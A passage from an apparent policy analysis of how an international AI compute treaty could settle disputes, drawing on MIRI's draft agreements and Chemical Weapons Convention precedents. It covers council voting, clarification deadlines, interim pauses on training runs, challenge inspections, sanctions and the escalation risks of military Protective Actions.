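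Excluding only the accused state would not have produced a consensus in any of the cases, because Russia and China voted against all three. Exclusion also makes little difference under majority voting, where the accused has one vote among many. It matters most in a very small council, like the one the later MIRI draft proposes.

### The two MIRI councils

The September 2025 draft would create a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the full membership would elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each Council member would have one vote and no veto, and the Council would decide by majority whether a state had broken the treaty.

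The accused could vote in its own case, because If Anyone Builds It includes no rule against this. It would need at least seven allies to defeat a finding if all 15 members voted. It could also try to prevent a vote by staying away with five other members, since the Council needs ten present. Designers could stop this tactic by letting a second meeting go ahead with whoever attends.

In the November version, the Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others later. Scher and colleagues wanted to reflect the two countries' lead in AI and to limit how many states are needed to change the rules. All "proactive" decisions require consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that replaces the secretariat.

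On a plain reading, the United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself. The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that the word does not cover a ruling on past conduct, but the articles on the Council and on disputes provide no other voting rule. They also do not stop an accused member from voting. Any other country would have no vote in its own case, although it could escape a finding if either power protected it. China voted against all three findings on Syria and Iran, so a Council of this kind would have adopted none of them.

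The November version relies less on a common verdict. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them all its information unfiltered. Each government would then reach its own conclusion. This arrangement is fast, and neither government would have to trust an international staff with the decision. But third countries might hesitate to hand over records that would go straight to two foreign governments.

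The United States and the Soviet Union relied on a similar arrangement under their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In 1983, the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but the American government considered it an early-warning radar, which the treaty allowed only on the edge of a country's territory. Both governments could see the building, but no third party could rule on its purpose, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The six-year dispute did limited damage because the radar was never finished, whereas a training run would have ended within the first few weeks of such a dispute.

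Having no judge is also dangerous when one side acts alone. Under the November version, the Council would review whether an attack on a data centre was necessary and proportionate. If the United States or China carried out the attack, it could presumably block a ruling against itself there too. Each side could then accuse the other of a violation, with no official finding on either claim.

Reverse consensus suits a two-member council better than excluding the disputing states. Under reverse consensus, a jointly appointed panel's finding would stand unless both governments rejected it. Exclusion would not solve the problem because, if China questioned an American cluster, excluding both states would leave the Council empty, and excluding only the United States would make China the sole judge.

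Both governments may well refuse to let outsiders rule on their most valuable technology if a finding automatically brought sanctions. They might accept a panel that ruled only on whether the facts in an explanation were true and accounted for the anomaly, and left governments to decide whether there had been a violation. The panel could not force a superpower to comply, but other countries would at least know which explanation the experts had rejected.

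### Tests that both sides accept in advance

Some cases hardly need a judge, because the parties can agree beforehand on a test that will settle them. The agreement would have to specify who runs the test, what counts as a match, how large a remaining gap is acceptable and how long the test may take. As with false-alarm rates, governments should decide these points before they see the data.

Suppose a state says that it used the 250,000 missing chip-hours to answer customers' queries, and re-running a sample of the queries reproduces the recorded answers. If producing all the recorded answers would have taken 240,000 chip-hours, then 10,000 remain unexplained, enough for about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If the agreed tolerance is 10²³ FLOP, the case closes automatically because the unexplained amount is below it.

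The tolerance has to suit the agreement's limits. An unexplained remainder of 10,000 chip-hours is negligible under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could hide an unapproved run under MIRI's November version, which requires advance approval for training above 10²² FLOP.

If a state says that its 300 missing chips are in a storeroom, matching serial numbers would show only that the chips are there now. The state could have used them at a secret site and brought them back the night before the inspection. The test for accepting its explanation should therefore also require evidence from the disputed dates, such as a warehouse log or a sealed container that inspectors had already checked.

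Failing a test should not automatically count as a violation. A re-run may fail because an engineer supplied the wrong settings file, so the state should have one chance to correct such a mistake within the same deadline. If the second re-run also fails, the case would go to the panel, which could examine why the results differed.

Agreed tests are least useful when the dispute is about purpose or responsibility. The laboratories that analysed the barrels in Syria could identify the chemicals inside, but not who had buried the barrels or whether officials had deliberately left them out of the declaration. A re-run can confirm that a cluster answered customers, but not whether the company also used those answers to train its next model. A test also cannot settle what a treaty term means. And if a suspicion rests on intelligence about a secret site, there may be no declared records to test.

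### Experts already inside the company

Two companies began a small experiment in expert access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

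OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded experts could assess a company's reply to a clarification request much sooner than a team that first had to negotiate access and learn how the company stored its records. METR's visits to OpenAI earlier in the year totaled six days, about twice as long as a 100,000-chip cluster needs to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An expert who already knew the job-scheduling software could start checking a disputed run within an hour of the request.

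METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives an early indication of how redaction works in practice. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its conclusion, and it also said that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration. Readers learned METR's views, even those unwelcome to Anthropic, but could not check much of the reasoning.

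Customers and researchers may accept a conclusion on those terms because they trust METR. A rival government probably would not, since Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and can presumably end the arrangements. Both governments would need to approve the members of a treaty panel, and neither should be able to dismiss them during a case.

The agreement could let the requested state redact evidence, but never the panel's conclusions on whether the facts were true and whether they explained the anomaly. The panel should also be free to state that a redaction had removed something important. Any right to delay publication should apply only to the public version. Both governments would receive the conclusions at once, because the training run in question could finish during even a three-day delay.

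## What should follow a missed deadline or a failed explanation?

The agreement has to attach consequences to both a missed deadline and a panel's conclusion, because neither stops a training run by itself. Some consequences can start automatically, while others should wait for governments to vote.

### Why a deadline needs a default

The Chemical Weapons Convention's clarification rules set no consequence for a late reply, so if nobody makes a decision, the suspected activity continues by default. A state with something to hide gains time by staying silent, and an honest but busy ministry has little reason to hurry.

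Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents starts a forbidden run just as a request arrives, and the state has 35 hours to reply. If a pause starts automatically when that deadline passes and takes six hours to carry out, the run stops at about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well short of a 10²⁵ threshold. If the Council instead needs two more days to meet and vote for a pause, the run finishes 13 hours before the vote.

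A consequence should be automatic only if anyone can check what triggered it and it is easy to reverse. For example, a job could be paused automatically when a reply is late or omits the list of jobs, because anyone can see either failure without weighing evidence, and the operator can restart the job. A finding of violation depends on judgment, and sanctions are hard to undo, so both need a decision.

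| Event | What starts automatically | What needs a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late acknowledgement | The secretariat tells all members and checks the cluster's instruments | Nothing further |
| Late or incomplete preliminary account | Extra monitoring, and a pause if a run could finish during the inquiry | Keeping the pause once a complete reply has arrived |
| Late full account | The panel judges the case on the evidence it has | Any finding of violation |
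| Explanation rejected by the panel | A 30-day limit on the cluster's capacity | Renewing the limit, a finding of violation and sanctions |

Automatic measures will sometimes hurt honest states, especially those with unprepared operators. But a state can end a pause by sending the missing facts, which also gives it a reason to prepare.

### What happened when Russia and the United States were late

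The consequence of a missed deadline need not be a punishment. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states ten years to destroy their stockpiles and allowed extensions of up to five more, which made 29 April 2012 the final deadline. According to the OPCW, by the end of 2011 Libya had destroyed 54 per cent of its most dangerous class of weapons, Russia 60 per cent and the United States 90 per cent. Arms Control Today reported that Russia and the United States had acknowledged they would be late.

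Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided what would follow a missed deadline five months before it fell, in the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). If the Director-General reported that weapons remained after the deadline, each late state had to submit a detailed plan with its own completion date, report on its progress at every regular Council session, and invite Council representatives to visit its destruction plants. The members imposed no sanctions, and they recorded that the delays were unrelated to the three states' commitment to the treaty.

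Iran objected that the decision should have recognised the delays as noncompliance, reported them to the United Nations and set a strict new time limit. Koplow's *Train Wreck* called the American and Russian delays a "blatant transgression" of one of the treaty's most basic duties. Both criticisms had some merit, because the late states chose their own new dates. Russia chose December 2015, Libya December 2016 and the United States September 2023. Russia missed its new date by almost two years. But all three states finished, the last being the United States in July 2023, and none left the treaty.

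*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) compares this approach to the procedures in environmental treaties, which try to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The harsher options would have been awkward to use, because suspending the rights of the two countries with by far the largest stockpiles would not have sped up destruction and might have made those countries less willing to admit inspectors.

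An AI agreement could work the same way as the decision. Governments agreed on the response before anyone had missed the deadline, and a factual report from the Director-General was enough to trigger it, so they did not have to win a vote against a superpower in May 2012.

The leniency itself is harder to copy for AI compute. Inspectors could watch the remaining chemical weapons, and the stock kept shrinking, so delay did not increase the danger. But a forbidden training run gets closer to completion every hour, so states can safely be patient about a late explanation only once they know the suspected work has stopped.

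### Three interim measures

An interim measure is a temporary restriction that applies before any finding of violation. Published research offers little detail on how to design one for AI. Scher and Thiergart, for example, exclude responses to violations from their survey. The table lists three possible measures, from mildest to most severe. The costs assume a rough rental price of $2 an hour for an H100.

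| Measure | Cost to an innocent state | How monitors verify it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | They read sealed meters on site | When the panel closes the case, or after 90 days unless the panel renews it |
| Pause on the flagged workload | About $480,000 a day for a job on 10,000 chips | Power readings show that the chips are idle | When the panel accepts the explanation, or 72 hours after a complete preliminary account unless the panel renews it |
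| Limit on the cluster's capacity | About $4.6 million a day if a 100,000-chip cluster may use only 5,000 chips | They check seals on switched-off racks and disconnected cables | When the panel accepts the explanation, or after 30 days unless the Council renews it |

**Extra monitoring** could begin with cameras, tamper-evident packaging and an electricity meter on each server's power unit, which Baker and colleagues suggest as a way to count chip-hours. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. To limit the risk of spying, they could read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could take apart a random sample to check for unauthorised functions.

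Monitors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues propose that employees visit an office secured by the verifier, and that every visit last equally long so that the company cannot tell who reported something. A company under suspicion might dislike these interviews more than the meters, but the interviews would take only a few hours of work.

**A pause** is much more expensive, so it should not follow every alarm. Monitors might raise about one false alarm a day, and if each led to a two-day pause at a 10,000-chip cluster, innocent operators would lose about $350 million a year. During a 30-day inquiry, a cluster of fewer than about 9,700 H100-equivalents cannot take a new run to 10²⁵ FLOP, so extra monitoring would be enough without a pause, unless the run might have started before the inquiry.

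Clusters above about 290,000 H100-equivalents are the exception, since the disputed work there must pause as soon as the request arrives. To limit mistaken pauses, the agreement could require two independent signs of training before anyone sends such a request.

Pausing a training run that turns out to be innocent does little harm beyond the delay, since engineers can resume it from a saved copy. Stopping a service that customers depend on does more damage, so the operator could keep it running on small groups of chips with capped outside connections. Monitors would also have to make sure that a paused job did not resume elsewhere, by sealing its saved copies or watching the state's other large clusters.

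The rule for when a pause expires determines who benefits from delay. If a pause lapsed after a fixed number of days, the requested state could wait it out in silence. If it lasted until the case was over, a rival could keep a competitor's cluster idle by raising new questions. Starting the 72 hours only when a complete preliminary account arrives addresses both problems, because the pause continues until the state provides that account and then ends on schedule even if the rival has more questions.

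**A capacity limit** restricts the whole site. It makes sense when the operator cannot separate the flagged job from the rest, or when the panel has rejected the explanation and no longer trusts the operator's account of what is running. If the site were limited to 5,000 H100-equivalents, a new run would need 58 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves time for a full investigation.

The same limit would leave less than six days if the threshold were 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of compute at which a policy stops working. As dangerous training needs less compute, capacity limits must tighten until limiting a cluster is little different from closing it.

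States would accept these measures more readily if innocent operators received compensation. A common fund could pay part of their losses when the panel accepts an explanation, but not losses caused by the state's late reply. Honest states would then have another reason to answer quickly.

A pause would also normally depend on the suspected state to carry it out. Some proposals would remove this dependence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that enforcement could include revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or using chips that shut down at a FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. They discuss these as ways to discourage withdrawal but leave them out of their draft.

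A licence that expires unless others renew it is the strongest default, since the chips stop if nobody acts. But a rival could disable a whole industry by refusing to renew it, and the licensing system would be an obvious target for hackers. Permanent shutdown is especially unsuitable as an interim measure because an innocent state could never use its chips again. Governments would probably accept hardware that enforces these licences only if it caused a short, reversible pause.

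### How a challenge inspection works

If documents and meter readings do not settle the matter, inspectors can visit the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. In its request to the Council and the Director-General, the requesting state must say which rule it thinks the other state has broken and provide the information behind its suspicion.

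The inspection then goes ahead unless the Council stops it within 12 hours, which requires three-quarters of all its members to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Meanwhile, the Director-General prepares the inspection team and must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border or airport.

The steps that follow are slower. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the time limits in the table. The last column is for a case in which the inspectors arrive exactly 12 hours after the notice and the state uses all the time it is allowed.

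| Step | Limit | Hours after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors arrive in the country | At least 12 hours after notice | 12 |
| The state begins recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival | 24 |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after arrival | 48 |
| Talks about the site's exact boundary end | 72 hours after inspectors reach it | 120 |
| Inspectors get access inside | 108 hours after arrival | 120 |
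| Inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | 204 |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to base | 276, plus travel |

Inspectors could therefore have to wait five days to enter a site. By then, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Declared facilities have shorter limits. The state must bring the team to the edge of the site within 24 hours, and for most of these facilities it can spend no more than three hours on briefings before letting the team in. On the same assumptions, inspectors would enter 39 hours after the notice, which would leave them 31 hours to find out what the cluster was running before it reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

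Both MIRI drafts shorten the wait to 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The Convention exempts departing staff and their private cars from inspection. That is reasonable for nerve agent stored in drums, but not for model files, which someone could carry out on a disk in a pocket. Neither the Convention nor the drafts' inspection rules mention network cables, through which an operator could send out a finished model in under half an hour. An AI agreement should therefore require all outgoing network traffic to be recorded from the moment of notice.

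The drafts set no deadline for the Council to approve the inspection, so they lose some of the time they save. Under the Convention, by contrast, preparations begin at once and the Council's discussions are not allowed to delay them.

No state had ever requested a challenge inspection when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". The inspection timetable is therefore as untested as the clarification deadlines. Governments may have feared losing face if inspectors found nothing, or prompting a request in return. Challenge inspections also become a weaker deterrent the longer they go unused, so an AI agreement might schedule practice inspections alongside its practice clarification requests.

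### When the accused sits on the Council

The voting rule determines how easily a Council member can keep inspectors away from its own territory.

| Rule | What it takes | If the accused is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The inspection proceeds unless 31 of the 41 members vote to stop it | It cannot vote, and neither can the requesting state |
| MIRI, September 2025 | A majority of the 15-member Council must approve | It can vote, and with seven allies it can block the inspection |
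| MIRI, November 2025 | The Council must approve by consensus | It can block the inspection alone |

Inspections are by far the hardest to block under the Convention's rule. If both states in the dispute are Council members, the other 39 decide, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote against it. Abstentions therefore help the inspection go ahead, whereas under the September rule on If Anyone Builds It they might leave it without enough support.

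Under the November rule, the United States or China could also veto an inspection of an ally. Inspectors' continuing access to declared clusters partly makes up for this, but challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites. Intelligence might reveal a suspicious building but not what is inside, and either country could veto the inspection.

If a two-member Council copied the Convention's rule, both states would be excluded from the decision and nobody could stop an inspection, however frivolous the request. The standing panel of experts could screen requests instead. It might have six hours to reject a request as abusive, and the inspection would proceed if the panel did nothing.

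The drafts also allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. This limit protects states from harassment, but it applies regardless of who requests the inspections. A government friendly to the inspected state could therefore use up the 20 by requesting visits to harmless sites. The Council would have to approve those visits, but it might see no reason to refuse. Limiting how many inspections each state may request would prevent this.

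### Preventing abuse and spying

If inspections are easy to start, states can misuse them. A government could invent a suspicion to help one of its companies learn how a rival cools a new kind of chip. The Convention lets the Council review afterwards whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection, and consider making that state pay some of the cost.

In an AI agreement, the requesting state should pay under this cost rule only if the panel finds that it invented or distorted its evidence. A state that reported a real but misleading meter reading would owe nothing. A pause would cost far more than an inspection team. Ten idle days at a 100,000-chip cluster would cost $48 million at the price assumed above. If a requesting state had to pay whenever its suspicion proved wrong, only rich countries would dare to make a request.

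Several rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention limit what inspectors can learn. Nationals of the two states in dispute cannot join the team. The requesting state may send an observer. The inspected state can refuse that person, but the refusal is recorded in the final report. Inspectors may not keep material that proves irrelevant, and the inspected state can ask the secretariat to remove confidential details before the report circulates.

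The most important protection is managed access, under which the inspected state and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The state can cover equipment, remove papers, and let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspicion.

Copying these rules directly would defeat the purpose of inspecting a cluster, because they permit covering computers and logging them off. Computers are incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, but at a data centre they hold most of the evidence. An AI agreement would have to list what the operator can never hide, such as chip serial numbers, cable connections, meters and the job queue. The operator could keep model weights, code and customers' data covered, and inspectors would test them only through the sealed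 procedures agreed for preserved records.

In the November draft, Scher and colleagues tell inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but this conflicts with their rule that the United States and China receive everything unfiltered. A third country would therefore have good reason to limit what inspectors saw.

### The Conference, the Security Council and sanctions

Once the responsible body has found a violation, the remaining steps are political. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council can first ask the state to fix the problem by a set date. If the state fails to do so, the Conference may suspend its rights, as it did with Syria, and in serious cases recommend sanctions. The most serious cases go to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

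The September draft keeps a conference of all members, but the November draft has none. Under both drafts, the Council can order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the forcible measures described below.

The UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement, are both permanent members, so each could veto sanctions against itself. Council sanctions might work against a smaller state that neither of them wished to protect.

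Even unanimous sanctions can fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. For AI, an obvious sanction is to stop selling the state chips. This could slow a programme over several years, and might deter a state that was planning for the long term. But it would not stop a run due to finish within days, because the state would still have the chips it already owns.

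A state could also try to avoid the consequences by leaving the agreement. The November draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters during that time. A government willing to do this would probably stay, but the rule is still useful because keeping the chips would be a visible breach that nobody would have to prove.

### Protective Actions and the risk of a faster crisis

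The last resort in both MIRI drafts is a Protective Action, such as a cyberattack or an air strike. Any member may take one if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The attacker must keep the action necessary and proportionate, and must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues argue that states already take such actions without written rules. They cite Stuxnet, the computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly an American and Israeli operation, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. In their view, putting the threat in writing makes it a clearer deterrent and lets the agreement restrict how states use it. Their plan includes the fast dispute procedure because a government that expects a ruling to take months may decide not to wait.

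The restrictions on attacks are weaker than they look, because states are supposed to try sanctions, visa bans and the Security Council first except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A 100,000-chip cluster can exceed the drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so almost any suspicion about a large cluster would qualify as time-sensitive. The drafts also presume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so evidence of one oversized training run might be enough to justify an attack.

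The legal basis is doubtful as well. The drafts cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many governments reject any right to strike first against a distant threat. A country whose data centre had just been bombed would also be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate.

Short deadlines combined with prepared responses can also escalate a crisis faster than people can manage it. On 23 July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. Serbia replied on time and accepted most of them, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations the same evening and declared war three days later. The deadline had left other governments almost no time to mediate, and Austria-Hungary's army had its plans ready. In an AI dispute, an incomplete reply from a tired official at hour 36 could similarly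 trigger a series of prepared steps that nobody chose at the time.

This objection is strongest against deadlines that lead towards force. It is much weaker against an automatic pause, which stops the suspected run and gives both governments more time to talk. The agreement should therefore have separate rules for pauses and for force. A late reply or a rejected explanation should never by itself authorise a Protective Action, and no state should be allowed to use force while monitors can confirm that the disputed work has stopped.

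That protection would cover declared clusters, where monitors can confirm a pause within minutes. It would not help with a suspected secret site whose owner denied its existence, because monitors would have nothing to confirm. Quick access for inspectors matters most there, because a government that cannot look inside a building may decide to bomb it.
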